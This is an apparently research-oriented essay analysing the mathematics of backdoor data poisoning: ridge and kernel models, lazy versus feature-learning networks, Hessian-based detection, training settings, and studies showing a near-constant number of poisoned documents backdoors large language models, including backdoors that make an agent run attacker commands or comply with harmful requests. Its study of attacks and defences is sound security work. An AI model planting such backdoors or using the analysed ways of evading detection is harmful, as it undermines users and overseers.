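Fine-tuning, in which a pretrained network continues to train on new data, lies between frozen features and training from scratch. The criterion of Chizat and colleagues, which gives a rough estimate of how far the features will move, is proportional to the distance between the network's initial outputs and the labels. If the outputs start at zero and the labels are ±1, this distance is 1. If the network already fits the clean data, only the poisoned samples contribute, and the root-mean-square distance is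 r√θ, or 0.2 for r = 2 and θ = 0.01. If the derivatives in the criterion are the same in both cases, the criterion is five times smaller for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is then closer to the lazy regime, and features measured beforehand are a better guide than they are for training from scratch.

The advantage is smaller if the new task differs so much from the old one that the network must first learn to fit the clean data. The criterion also measures total movement, which could be small and still enlarge the trigger's image considerably, because the poisoned samples all push the features in a similar direction.

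## Is it feature learning or only nonlinearity?

Seddik and Seddik's quadratic neuron has a squared feature that points at the trigger, while ridge regression on raw inputs has no squared feature. Their comparison therefore introduces both the squaring and the alignment with the trigger at once, and either could account for the change from θ^(−1/2) to θ^(−1/4). To separate them, we need a model whose squared features were fixed before the attacker chose a trigger.

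### A fixed model that already contains the detector

Take least squares on the inputs x₁, …, x_d together with all their products xᵢxⱼ, squares included. Training changes only the weights on these features, so the model is linear in fixed features. Yet it can respond to the square of any direction u, because

(u·x)² = Σᵢⱼ uᵢuⱼxᵢxⱼ.

For two inputs and u = (0.6, 0.8), the square (u·x)² expands to 0.36x₁² + 0.96x₁x₂ + 0.64x₂². For any trigger the attacker picks, some setting of the weights gives the matching detector.

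None of the papers discussed here works out whether least squares would give that setting, but the calculation is short in the data model of Seddik and Seddik. Let the inputs be scaled so that clean data have variance 1 in every direction within each class, and let the trigger have length A and be perpendicular to the class difference. Let t be an input's coordinate along the trigger and s its coordinate along the class difference. The mean of s is −S in the source class and +S in the target class.

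Without poison, the best fit gives every product zero weight. Reversing the sign of all the inputs swaps the two classes, so the best fit must change sign too, but the products stay the same.

When a small share π of the source class is poisoned, the new weight on a feature is, to first order, π/2 times the average of feature × remaining error over the poisoned samples, divided by the feature's variance in clean data. Multiplying this weight by the feature's value on a triggered input gives the feature's contribution to the shift. Three features that involve the trigger contribute. As before, r is the gap between the false label and the clean model's answer.

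| Feature | Contribution to the shift |
|---|---|
| t | rπA²/2 |
| t², minus its clean average | rπA⁴/4, for large A |
| ts | πA²S²/(1 + S²) |

Products of t with the other coordinates average to zero over the poisoned samples. For S = 1.5 and A = 6, the squared term is 18 times the linear term and 22 times the mixed term.

If π shrinks while A grows so that πA⁴ stays constant, πA² goes to zero and only the squared term remains. With unlimited data, the shift then becomes r · πA⁴/(πA⁴ + 4), which is the quadratic neuron's formula. The variation in the output also approaches the same limit in both models, so they have the same attack success rate and budget curve, α ∝ π^(−1/4). This happens without any feature moving, so the fourth power comes from the squaring.

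Seddik and Seddik's rule for partly learned features supports the same conclusion. Under it, even the small overlap of a randomly frozen neuron, typically T/√d, dominates once the trigger is strong enough. For d = 1,000 and T = 1, the trigger strength must be about 1,400 standard deviations. The frozen neuron is linear in practice, but its exponent is also −1/4 in the limit of ever rarer poison.

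### Lazy networks with many neurons

The many frozen neurons of a lazy network can together fit functions that a single one can't. *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) compares lazy and fully trained networks with squared activations, using Gaussian inputs and unlimited data. In the lazy network, the gradient features of neuron j are proportional to (wⱼ·x)x, so the output is a sum of terms (wⱼ·x)(aⱼ·x), where wⱼ is random and aⱼ is learned. Once the random weights span all d input directions, such sums can form any quadratic function. With at least d neurons, the lazy network's error on a quadratic target therefore vanishes, as it does with full training.

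A lazy network with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 neurons therefore has the trigger detector available, and the calculation above applies to it. Rectified linear units also supply a quadratic term. For inputs of equal length, the tangent kernel of an infinitely wide two-layer network with trained first-layer weights is proportional to u/4 + u²/(2π) + …, where u is the cosine of the angle between the two inputs and π here is the usual constant.

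With fewer neurons than inputs, the lazy network fits the target only along random directions. If the target is the square of a single direction, the formula of Ghorbani and colleagues implies that a network with N neurons and d inputs misses a share (1 − N/d)² of the target's variance, which is a quarter when N = d/2. For a backdoor, losing a quarter of the detector reduces πA⁴ to 0.75πA⁴, so the attacker needs a trigger about 7% stronger, but the exponent doesn't change.

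Random features with only the last layer trained do much worse than a fully trained network. If N is only proportional to d, they capture almost none of such a target. A fully trained network finds the target's most important directions, so one neuron can fit the square of the input's component along one direction. In this setting, feature learning reduces the number of neurons needed from about 1,000 to one.

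Ghorbani and colleagues also studied two classes with the same centre and different covariances, which a linear classifier can't separate. The lazy models behaved much as before. The best possible network did strictly better, but the paper doesn't prove that gradient descent finds it.

### What the fixed features cost in data

For d = 1,000 inputs there are 500,500 squares and products. Least squares without a penalty needs at least one sample per weight, so it needs at least 500,500 samples to determine all their weights.

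Kernel methods can work with fewer samples than weights, but they need roughly d² samples to fit more than the linear part of a target. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues, 2019) proved this for inputs spread evenly over a sphere and any kernel that depends only on the inner product of its two inputs. This includes the tangent kernels of infinitely wide, fully connected networks of any depth with the usual Gaussian initial weights. Such a kernel treats all directions alike, so it gives equal weight to roughly d²/2 independent quadratic functions, and a smaller sample can't single one out.

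At d = 1,000, the d² threshold is about a million samples. A single trained neuron needs only d log d samples to learn a one-neuron target, or about 6,900, ignoring constants and some technical conditions on the activation function. CIFAR-10 pictures have 3,072 colour values each, so d² is 9.4 million, nearly 200 times the number of training pictures.

In simulations with 30 and 50 inputs, the lazy network's error on a quadratic target fell as the number of samples grew, but on a cubic target it never did better than a constant guess. Width can also limit what the network fits. Mei and Montanari had calculated the exact error of random features when the number of samples n and the width N are both proportional to the number of inputs d. Ghorbani and colleagues conjectured that beyond this range, the smaller of n and N determines what such a model can fit. They also expected fixed features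 to need less data when the inputs lie close to a low-dimensional subspace, as photographs may.

These theorems measure error averaged over ordinary inputs, though. A backdoor only has to change the output on triggered inputs, and poisoned samples share a trigger that makes them unusually similar to one another. A rough estimate, again not from any of these papers, shows how much this helps. Take the quadratic kernel (x·x′)² with n far below d²/2 and m poisoned samples. Two poisoned samples have a kernel value of about A⁴ because they share the trigger. A poisoned sample's kernel value with itself is about (d + A²)², since its squared length is d + A². Fitting the false labels through this kernel gives

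shift ≈ r · mA⁴/(mA⁴ + d² + 2dA²).

The term mA⁴ comes from what the poisoned samples have in common. The terms d² + 2dA² come from products specific to each sample, which let the model memorise a false label without learning the trigger.

The table gives the strength A needed for a 90% success rate with S = 1.5 and d = 1,000. The limited-data column is for 10,000 samples, of which either 50 or 5 are poisoned.

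| π | Linear model, unlimited data | All products, 10,000 samples | All products, unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 25 | 18 | 6.0 |
| 0.001 | 79 | 41 | 10.6 |

So the fixed products still help the attacker when there are only a hundredth as many samples as the theorem requires for fitting quadratic functions in general. But the trigger has to be three to four times as strong as with unlimited data. The exponent between the two rows is about −0.35. A shortage of data moves the exponent back towards the linear value of −0.5, because memorising individual samples becomes easier as the trigger gets longer.

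A neuron aligned with the trigger direction has only one squared feature to fit, so it needs far fewer samples. The fourth-power law is a property of squared features, and feature learning may contribute only the sample efficiency that makes the law hold at realistic sample sizes. This assumes that training can find the direction from a few dozen poisoned samples.

### Other fixed kernels

Squares are only one kind of nonlinearity. In Granziol's formula for a tight cluster of poisoned samples, the trigger's strength α enters only through the kernel value k. For the kernel (x·x′)^q and a dominant trigger, k is about α^(2q), so the budget curve is α ∝ θ^(−1/(2q)). The exponent is −1/2 for q = 1, −1/4 for q = 2 and −1/6 for q = 3.

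For the Gaussian kernel exp(−distance²/2ℓ²), two nearly identical samples have k ≈ 1 however strong their trigger is. Once the trigger moves inputs much further than the length scale ℓ, making it stronger does not help the attacker, and the budget curve does not follow a power law. All these models have fixed features. An exponent of −1/4 measured in a deep network would rule out ridge regression on raw inputs, but it would not by itself show that the network had learned its features.

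### When a backdoor leaves no curvature

Granziol's main result concerns detection, and here too a fixed nonlinear kernel can depart from ridge regression. He asks when poison becomes visible in the input Hessian of a kernel ridge regression. For squared loss, the main part of this matrix of second derivatives has a single non-zero eigenvalue, the squared slope ‖∇f‖² of the output f, and its eigenvector points along the slope. At a triggered input, the poisoned cluster produces

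curvature = R · (shift)², with R = ‖∇k₀‖²/k₀²,

where k₀ is the kernel value between the triggered input and the cluster, and the gradient is taken with respect to that input. The poison becomes visible when this exceeds the background curvature C that the model would have anyway, so the condition is roughly (shift)² > C/R. While poison is rare, halving the number of poisoned samples halves the shift but cuts the curvature to a quarter.

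For the Gaussian kernel, R = r²/ℓ⁴, where r is the distance from the triggered input to the cluster. At r = ℓ, the kernel value k₀ is 0.61. At r = ℓ/10, it is 0.995, so the attack has almost its full effect, while R is a hundred times smaller. Granziol calls this range the near-clone regime. R is small there because the output peaks over the poisoned samples and is nearly flat close to the peak.

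A linear model can't form a hill, because its slope is the same everywhere. To raise the output by some amount over a distance α, it needs a slope of at least that amount divided by α, at triggered inputs as well as clean ones. When the trigger dominates the input, R is about 1/α², and bringing the test input closer to the poison doesn't reduce it further. Granziol describes R as of order one for linear kernels, which holds only if the inputs are scaled to a length of about one. Ridge regression can also hide a strong trigger, as the random-data formula showed, but only by spreading the rise in output over a long distance, whereas a Gaussian kernel can have zero slope at the triggered input itself.

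Granziol's proof leaves out the second part of the Hessian, (f − y)∇²f, where y is the label. At the top of the hill, this part is zero only if the model fits the false label exactly. It is equally large in every direction there, so it wouldn't reveal the trigger, but the total curvature may not be zero.

The other qualification is that nonlinearity makes the invisible range possible, but reaching it with photographs may require learned features. In pixel space, two different pictures with the same trigger are usually much further apart than a picture and its own triggered copy. If the length scale were large enough to make the two triggered pictures near-clones, the kernel would barely distinguish a triggered picture from its clean copy. Granziol's evidence that triggered pictures cluster comes from the last hidden layer of a trained network.

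### The tests on MNIST and CIFAR

On MNIST, Granziol tested only linear regression, which classified 85% of digits correctly, against about 90% for logistic regression. The trigger was a four-pixel square in the corner of 10% of the digits. As in his earlier work with Flynn, the predicted weight changes closely matched those from retraining. This supports the linear formulas, but the experiment doesn't test the near-clone regime.

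Granziol's 110-layer CIFAR networks, trained with an L-shaped trigger and poison fractions from 0.001 to 0.03, showed the gap between attack success and visibility that the theory predicts. But he doesn't estimate R or C for these networks, so the visibility condition remains untested. The theory also describes the Hessian at a triggered input, while the experiments average it over a dataset. In one variant, that dataset contains only clean pictures, so visibility depends on whether the hill's slopes extend as far as those pictures, and the flatness of its top doesn't matter.

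Part of the gap comes from looking at only one eigenvector. In CIFAR-10 runs with a fixed set of poisoned images and a penalty on the input gradient, Granziol recorded which eigenvector best matched the trigger and how closely, where 1 is perfect alignment.

| Poison fraction θ | Best-matching eigenvector | Overlap with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.008 | Third | 0.67 |
| 0.009 | Second | 0.79 |
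| 0.01 | Second | 0.94 |
| 0.02 | First | 0.95 |

At θ = 0.01, a defender who checked only the first eigenvector would have missed a trigger that appeared almost perfectly in the second. A different attack, which warps the whole picture so slightly that people don't notice, left a grid pattern in the leading eigenvector even at θ = 0.001. A change that is hard to see in a picture can therefore still be easy to see in the Hessian.

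Granziol also proposes the gradient penalty as a defence. It penalises a model whose loss changes quickly with the input. For a linear kernel, it amounts to a larger ridge penalty, and for the Gaussian kernel, to a larger length scale ℓ. A larger ℓ lowers r/ℓ, which makes the near-clone condition, r much smaller than ℓ, easier to satisfy, not harder as Granziol concludes. A larger ℓ could still weaken the attack, because the poisoned examples would then raise the model's output on clean pictures as well as triggered ones, and the model would have to offset that rise to fit the correct labels.

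With θ = 0.02 and random crops and flips of the training pictures, raising the penalty strength from 10,000 to 100,000 cut the attack success rate from 82.1% to 6.6% and clean accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. But when Granziol trained for 450 passes over the data instead of 90, the attack succeeded 70.7% of the time even under the stronger penalty, with a clean accuracy of 79.1%. This contradicts his conclusion that the combined measures produce networks "immune to data poisoning". The penalty seems mainly to have delayed the learning of the backdoor.

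## Does the way a network is trained matter?

For ridge regression, the training method doesn't matter as long as training runs to the end. The penalised objective has a single minimum, so the learning rate and the starting weights affect how long training takes but not the solution it reaches. The same holds for the penalised convex losses that Flynn and colleagues study. For example, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* that a backdoor succeeds in a linear classifier that minimises its loss directly. The guarantee also holds for a classifier that solves the dual problem, a different optimisation with the same solution.

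Without a penalty, the starting weights can matter even in a linear model. If there are more features than samples, many weight vectors fit the data equally well, and gradient descent never changes the part of the starting weights that is perpendicular to every training sample. Starting from zero leads to the shortest weight vector that fits the data, which is the limit of the ridge solution as λ goes to zero. Starting from random weights leaves a random perpendicular part, which adds noise to the output.

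A deep network's loss generally has many minima, with or without a penalty, and training often stops before it reaches one. The amount of poison an attack needs could therefore depend on training choices that don't appear in the ridge formulas.

### A threefold change in learning rate

Granziol and Flynn trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 at two initial learning rates. They trained for 210 passes over the data and divided the rate by ten after each third of training. All results are percentages.

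| Poison fraction θ | Clean accuracy, rate 0.01 | Attack success, rate 0.01 | Clean accuracy, rate 0.03 | Attack success, rate 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 84.9 | 2.4 | 88.9 | 77.2 |
| 0.003 | 84.6 | 70.5 | 89.0 | 90.2 |
| 0.01 | 84.1 | 90.2 | 89.4 | 95.4 |
| 0.03 | 84.3 | 96.4 | 89.0 | 97.7 |
| 0.1 | 84.2 | 97.9 | 88.7 | 98.6 |
| 0.3 | 82.1 | 98.9 | 86.7 | 99.3 |

At θ = 0.001, or about 50 pictures, the slower network had practically no backdoor. Even without a backdoor, a classifier that gets 15% of pictures wrong and spreads its errors evenly over nine classes would choose the target class 1.7% of the time. Granziol and Flynn conclude that low learning rates reduce attack success disproportionately, and cite a similar observation by Chou and colleagues (2023) in diffusion models, which generate images.

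The gap between 2.4% and 77.2% is so large partly because attack success rises steeply with θ in this range. The amount of poison needed for equal success is a more informative comparison, and the slower network needs about three times as much. Attack success was 90.2% in the slower network at θ = 0.01 and in the faster one at θ = 0.003. The attack failed 3.6% of the time in the slower network at θ = 0.03 and 4.6% in the faster one at θ = 0.01. The next two pairs of failure rates in the table are 2.1% and 2.3%, then 1.1% and 1.4%. Attack success therefore seems to depend mainly on the learning rate multiplied by the poison fraction.

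Each number probably comes from a single run. Granziol and Flynn mention 24 runs for their grid of learning rates and weight decays, which would be one run for each combination of six poison fractions, two learning rates and two weight decays.

The slower network was also four to five percentage points less accurate on clean pictures, so it may have been less trained. Training it for three times as long would test this. If the gap in attack success disappeared, the learning rate would matter only because it changes the total amount of training.

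### Training time as a penalty

A linear model that stops early behaves much like one with a ridge penalty. Take the one-coordinate model without a penalty, start the trigger weight w at zero, and run k small steps of gradient descent at learning rate η. With τ = 2ηk, the weight is

w = rθα/(θα² + s²) · (1 − e^(−τ(θα² + s²))).

The fraction is the fully trained weight, and the bracket is the share of it that the model has learned so far. A ridge penalty of λ = 1/τ gives

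w = rθα/(θα² + s² + 1/τ).

The two expressions agree for very short and very long training. In between, the early-stopped weight is larger, but never by more than 30%. A model with many features behaves the same way along each principal direction of its training data, so one value of λ can represent training time in every direction.

Only the product ηk appears, so a third of the learning rate has the same effect as a third of the steps, or roughly as three times the penalty. To see what this does to an attack, we need the model with real classes. Let the class centres ±μ lie along a direction with variance s_μ² within each class. When the trigger is equally strong in training and testing, the formula for 50% attack success becomes

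θα² = (s² + λ) · ‖μ‖²/(‖μ‖² + s_μ² + λ).

If clean pictures vary little along the trigger, a larger penalty λ raises the required θα². With ‖μ‖² = s_μ² = 1 and s² = 0.1, it rises from 0.05 without a penalty to 0.37 at λ = 1. When s² = 4, the same penalty lowers it from 2 to 1.67. The model learns high-variance directions first, so a short training run learns the real classes and leaves a low-variance trigger direction mostly untouched.

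When λ is well above s² but well below ‖μ‖² + s_μ², the required poison fraction is nearly proportional to λ. In this range, cutting the learning rate to a third triples the poison needed, which is about what Granziol and Flynn's table shows. So the linear theory can accommodate the learning-rate effect if we treat the networks as incompletely trained linear models.

This agreement doesn't show that their features stayed fixed, though. In any gradient training, the poisoned samples contribute a share θ of each update, and the update is multiplied by the learning rate η. The result will therefore depend on ηθk as long as clean data barely counteract the trigger. Li and Liu analyse a convolutional network that does learn its features, and the time it needs to learn a trigger of strength α is proportional to 1/(θα³) at a fixed learning rate, so ηθk appears there too. The two accounts differ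 in how much stronger the trigger must be when the learning rate is lower. If the learning rate is cut to a third, the trigger must be √3 ≈ 1.7 times as strong under the linear theory, but only 3^(1/3) ≈ 1.4 times as strong in Li and Liu's model. The published table covers only one trigger strength, so it can't distinguish between them.

### How a larger penalty can help the attack

In these networks, less weight decay made attacks less successful at normal learning rates and low poison fractions. Granziol and Flynn connect this with their ridge formula for random labels, in which a larger λ shrinks the noise in the other weights faster than the trigger weight. When the number of features is small compared with the number of samples, the penalty multiplies the noise by about 1/(1 + λ) and the trigger weight by

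(1 + θα²)/(1 + θα² + λ),

which is closer to one. The ratio of signal to noise therefore improves, but never by more than a factor of 1 + θα². With c = 0.013, α = 10 and θ = 0.003, raising λ from 0 to 1 lowers the average output on triggered inputs from 0.23 to 0.13. The noise falls by half, and attack success rises from 97.6% to 98.7%.

Random labels make this possible because the clean model's average output is zero, so any positive shift helps the attacker. With real classes, a larger λ can make the attack harder, as it does for a low-variance trigger in the example above. When the average triggered input is still on the correct side of the boundary, less noise also hurts the attack, because fewer inputs cross by chance.

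The two experimental results are hard to reconcile using a single λ. Reducing weight decay corresponds to a smaller λ and reducing the learning rate to a larger one, yet both made the attack less successful. In a linear model, these changes move the solution in opposite directions along nearly the same path, so they should have opposite effects. The linear theory could fit both results only if the original settings happened to be close to the λ at which the attack is most successful.

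A simpler possible explanation is the rescaling inside residual networks. If multiplying a layer's weights by k leaves the output unchanged, the gradient becomes k times smaller while the weights become k times larger. The relative change per step therefore falls by a factor of k². Weaker weight decay lets the weights grow larger, which slows learning just as a lower learning rate does. Both changes would then protect the network by slowing its learning. Nobody seems to have tested this on poisoned networks. A test could vary weight decay while adjusting the learning rate to keep the relative step size constant.

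### Longer training under a gradient penalty

In the networks that Granziol trained with a gradient penalty at θ = 0.02, longer training raised both clean accuracy and attack success at every penalty strength.

| Penalty strength | Clean accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Clean accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9 | 82.1 | 84.2 | 88.2 |
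| 30,000 | 79.2 | 72.0 | 82.3 | 82.0 |
| 100,000 | 75.2 | 6.6 | 79.1 | 70.7 |

Training five times as long with the strongest penalty gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as the shorter run with the middle penalty. Longer training and a stronger penalty thus partly offset each other, as they would in a linear model.

The size of the jump in the last row is harder to explain with ridge regression. For a linear model with squared loss, the gradient penalty is equivalent to a larger λ. The trigger weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to θα² + s² + λ, so a larger λ makes the final value smaller and the approach faster. If a penalty is already suppressing the backdoor heavily, the trigger weight is close to its final value and more passes over the data should add little, but here they made most attacks succeed.

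Granziol's networks could have learned the backdoor late because of their cross-entropy loss, rather than because their features changed. This loss flattens out at high confidence, so the penalty for a poisoned sample rises as the trigger weight starts to grow, then falls once the model is confident of the false label. A linear classifier with this loss could also learn the backdoor late. It would be worth running the same comparison on logistic regression before attributing the delay to feature learning.

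### Starting weights and width

A ridge model has no counterpart to the size of a network's starting weights. In Li and Liu's network, halving this size, σ₀, doubles the time needed to learn both the trigger and the real classes. In this model, the starting size therefore affects how soon the backdoor appears but not which pattern the network learns first.

Training time can confound experiments that compare lazy and feature-learning networks. Small starting weights favour feature learning but also slow it down, so if training stops at a fixed time, a network that learns features might show less of a backdoor only because its training has progressed less. Seddik and Seddik don't give enough training details to rule this out in their comparison of lazy and feature-learning versions of one network.

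Peinemann and colleagues cover deeper networks, but with stricter conditions on how far the weights move. They study networks of rectified linear units without bias terms, trained by gradient descent with infinitely small steps on squared error. The attacker adds a single sample that points in a random direction and has the target label. They prove that if the sample is long enough and the layers are wide enough, then with high probability the network's output on that sample eventually comes close to the target label.

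The proof tracks how the poisoned sample and the clean samples influence each other through the tangent kernel as it changes during training. In a high-dimensional input space, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to all the clean data, so clean samples hardly interfere with a poisoned sample in that direction. Each layer makes the samples less perpendicular, so they interfere more. The cosine between two perpendicular inputs rises from 0 to about 0.32 after one random layer and about 0.49 after two. The poisoned sample therefore needs a larger norm than in a linear model to outweigh the clean samples.

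At test time, the attacker adds a multiple of the poisoned sample x* to an ordinary input x. Without bias terms, scaling the input scales the output, so

f(x + αx*) = α · f(x* + x/α).

For large α, x/α is tiny, so the output has the same sign as the output on the poisoned sample. This is how a linear model would respond to a very strong trigger, and it doesn't require the features to have stayed fixed. Bias terms would break the exact scaling.

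The theorem allows the features to move, but not far. If training changes a layer's weight matrix by at most ε in operator norm (the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector), the bound on how much the cosines between samples can change is at least 5.7ε per layer, until it reaches 2, the most that two cosines can differ. The bound therefore adds no information once ε reaches about 0.35. The starting matrix has an operator norm of at least about 1, so the guarantee applies only to networks whose weights stay fairly close to their random starting values.

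The required width is also far larger than is practical. It grows with the fourth power of the data's Gaussian mean width, a measure of how much space the data fill. For data that fill a unit ball in 784 dimensions, this fourth power is nearly ten million, and dividing by the fourth power of a small error tolerance makes the requirement larger still. Data confined to fewer dimensions would need less width. Peinemann and colleagues report that attacks on standard benchmarks worked with much shorter poisoned samples than the bounds require, so the theorems' conditions are sufficient but can't be used to predict when an attack will fail.

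None of the works discussed here varies width or starting scale on its own while measuring attack success in a trained deep network.

### Which samples does the network learn first?

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning* (2021), Yige Li and colleagues observed that networks fitted poisoned samples much faster than clean ones early in training. As a defence, they set aside the samples whose loss fell unusually quickly and then trained the network to unlearn them.

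A head start for the poison doesn't require feature learning. In the linear model, the trigger weight approaches its final value at a rate proportional to θα² + s², while the weight on the class direction does so at a rate proportional to ‖μ‖² + s_μ². A strong, frequent trigger therefore comes first, and a rare or weak one comes later. If each class pattern appears in a share 1/K of the samples and other variation is negligible, the linear model learns the trigger first when

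(trigger length/pattern length)² > 1/(θK).

Li and Liu's condition has a cube where the linear model's has a square. With ten patterns and θ = 0.01, the trigger must be more than 3.2 times as long as a class pattern to come first in the linear model, but only about 2.2 times as long in theirs. Feature learning therefore makes it easier for a strong trigger to come first, although in both models sufficiently rare poison comes last.

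The networks trained by Granziol and Flynn fit this prediction. With θ = 0.001 and the lower learning rate, the network reached 84.9% clean accuracy with practically no backdoor, so it had learned the classes but not the trigger. The result was similar with Granziol's strongest gradient penalty at θ = 0.02. Clean accuracy was only 3.9 percentage points higher after 450 passes than after 90, while attack success was 64 points higher. A defence that looks for samples with unusually low loss early in training could miss poison that the network learns this late.

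These results come from finished networks, whereas Yige Li and colleagues tracked the loss on training samples. The two measures can differ because a network may memorise 50 mislabelled pictures one by one without learning the trigger they share. The poisoned samples would then have a low training loss, but the trigger would fail on new pictures.

We might learn more about the features from the shape of the loss curve than from the order. In the linear model, the trigger weight grows fastest at the first step and then slows down. In Li and Liu's model, a neuron's overlap with the trigger grows slowly at first and then quickly. It has only doubled halfway to the time when the network learns the trigger, but by 90% of that time it is ten times its starting value. A long plateau followed by a sudden drop in the loss on poisoned samples would therefore be hard to explain with fixed features and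 squared loss.

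## Does the fraction or the number of poisoned samples matter?

Experiments on language models since late 2025 suggest that if 250 poisoned documents stay in a corpus while it grows a hundredfold, their trigger works about as well as before. The formulas so far depend mostly on the poison fraction θ, not on the number of poisoned samples. In this example θ falls to a hundredth, so by those formulas the trigger should work much less well.

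### 250 documents in pretraining

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained each size on about 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently, so the largest models were trained on 260 billion tokens. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and twice the usual number of tokens per parameter. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions. They trained every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

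The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger string and ordinary text otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's continuations, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 or 500 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

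The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, a share about 22 times smaller. The backdoor also appeared after models of different sizes had read similar numbers of poisoned documents, especially in the runs that used 500 of them.

Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. Souly and colleagues leave open whether a model would need more examples to learn a more complicated response than gibberish.

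### Larger models may need less poison

In the main experiment, the larger models were also trained on more text. More clean text might weaken the poison while more parameters strengthen it, so the two effects roughly cancel. Souly and colleagues consider this possibility and cite a 2024 study by Bowen and colleagues, which found larger models more susceptible to poisoning.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) compared models of different sizes trained on the same data. The researchers pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens with a poison fraction of 0.1%, then trained them on clean data to work as command-line assistants. The backdoor was meant to make the assistant run a command the attacker chose. With the more effective of two triggers, it worked on 13.1% of prompts at 0.6 billion parameters, 51.9% at 1.7 billion and 92.7% at 4 billion.

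These figures count a prompt as a success if any of 32 attempts succeeded. If all prompts were equally vulnerable, a success rate of 8% per attempt would be enough to produce the 92.7% figure. The later clean training may also have removed more of the backdoor from the smaller models. Even so, the increase with model size is large enough that some cancellation in the earlier study is plausible.

### One model and a hundred times more data

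Runs that change only the amount of clean data avoid this problem. Souly and colleagues took versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, saved at three points in its original training. They trained each version on a few batches of poison to teach it to switch from English to German after a trigger. With the same learning rate, four batches of poison were enough whether the model had already seen 35,000 or 142,000 batches of clean text.

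Their fine-tuning experiments cover a wider range of training set sizes. They taught GPT-3.5-turbo the same language switch with 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 samples. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned samples, which is 5–9% of the smallest set but 0.05–0.09% of the largest.

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a similar result for a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. An equation fitted to those runs implies that an 80% success rate takes about 30 poisoned samples among 1,000 and about 34 among 100,000. The equation's exact form means little, because Souly and colleagues found it by an automated search whose result depends on the operations they allowed. But the number of poisoned samples needed clearly depends only weakly on the size of the dataset.

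In the Llama experiment, the poison always made up half of the harmful requests, even when it was a tiny share of the whole dataset. For every poisoned sample, the training set contained one harmful request without the trigger, which the model learned to refuse, and all the additional clean data were harmless instructions. The language-switching experiment on GPT-3.5 doesn't have this limitation. Every clean sample in it was an English question with an English answer, so the data that taught the normal behaviour grew a hundredfold.

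Independent replications are scarce. *SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) also found, in 161 fine-tuning runs on one model, that the number of poisoned examples determined whether a backdoor took hold. The amount of clean data varied only fourfold across these runs, but that should have been enough to reveal a dependence on the fraction.

### Neither scaling law predicts a constant number

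Seddik and Seddik cite these findings as motivation and describe their own result as "a theoretical mechanism consistent with large-scale empirical observations". If the dataset grows a hundredfold around the same poisoned samples, the trigger must be 10 times as strong under the linear law and about 3.2 times as strong under the quadratic neuron's law. The second figure is closer to what Souly and colleagues found, but if a constant number of poisoned samples were enough at any dataset size, the trigger would not need to be stronger.

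Souly and colleagues also used the same trigger for all model sizes. When α is fixed, both laws reduce to a fixed θ, so the required number of poisoned documents should grow in proportion to the data. For the smallest model at the usual amount of data, the threshold was between 100 and 250 documents. Both laws therefore predict a threshold between about 2,200 and 5,400 documents for the largest model, but 250 were enough.

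The laws could still hold if larger models responded more strongly to the same trigger. The response would have to be 4.7 times as strong under the linear law and 2.2 times as strong under the quadratic neuron's law. Differences in model size can't explain the fine-tuning results, where the model stayed the same.

It is also unclear how to measure the strength of a text trigger, since a string is either present or absent. One could perhaps vary the string's length or repeat it. Souly and colleagues did not vary trigger strength, so their results contain no budget curve from which to estimate an exponent.

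### A trigger that clean data never use

Both laws assume that clean inputs vary along the trigger direction. To see why this matters, we can rewrite the one-coordinate ridge formula in terms of the number of poisoned samples, k = θn. Multiplying the numerator and denominator by n gives

shift = r · kα²/(kα² + ns² + Λ), with Λ = nλ.

The term ns² is the total resistance from clean data. It grows with the dataset, so a fixed number of poisoned samples loses its effect. But if clean inputs never vary along the trigger, s² = 0 and the formula becomes

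shift = r · kα²/(kα² + Λ).

Dataset size now matters only through the total penalty Λ. The next table shows what happens to 250 poisoned samples with α = 1. In one column Λ stays at 100, and in the other λ stays at 0.0001.

| Training samples n | Shift as a share of r, Λ fixed | Shift as a share of r, λ fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 71% | 71% |
| 10 million | 71% | 20% |
| 100 million | 71% | 2.4% |

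The number of poisoned samples determines the shift when Λ is fixed, and the fraction determines it when λ is fixed. With λ fixed, restoring the 71% shift at 100 million samples would take 25,000 poisoned samples. The model and the trigger are the same in both columns.

So a linear model can also give a constant number, and this finding alone can't tell us whether feature learning is responsible. The quadratic neuron behaves in the same way. If its feature direction points at a trigger that clean data never use, and only the weight on the squared feature changes, the shift is

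r · kα⁴/(kα⁴ + 4Λ).

Again, the number of poisoned samples matters if Λ is fixed, and the fraction matters if λ is fixed. The two models still differ in how the required strength depends on k, which Souly and colleagues didn't test.

### Training in a single pass

Nobody sets Λ directly when training a language model, but a single pass through the data has much the same effect as fixing it. For a linear model, stopping early resembles a ridge penalty of λ = 1/(2η × number of steps), where η is the learning rate. One pass through n samples in batches of size B takes n/B steps. This gives λ = B/(2ηn), and therefore

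Λ = B/(2η).

In a linear model trained in a single pass at a fixed learning rate and batch size, the effect of poisoning depends on the number of poisoned samples, not their fraction of the dataset. Each poisoned sample closes the same share of the remaining gap to the false label, and clean samples don't change the trigger weight because they have no component along the trigger. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned in a single pass, so even a linear model could have produced their main result.

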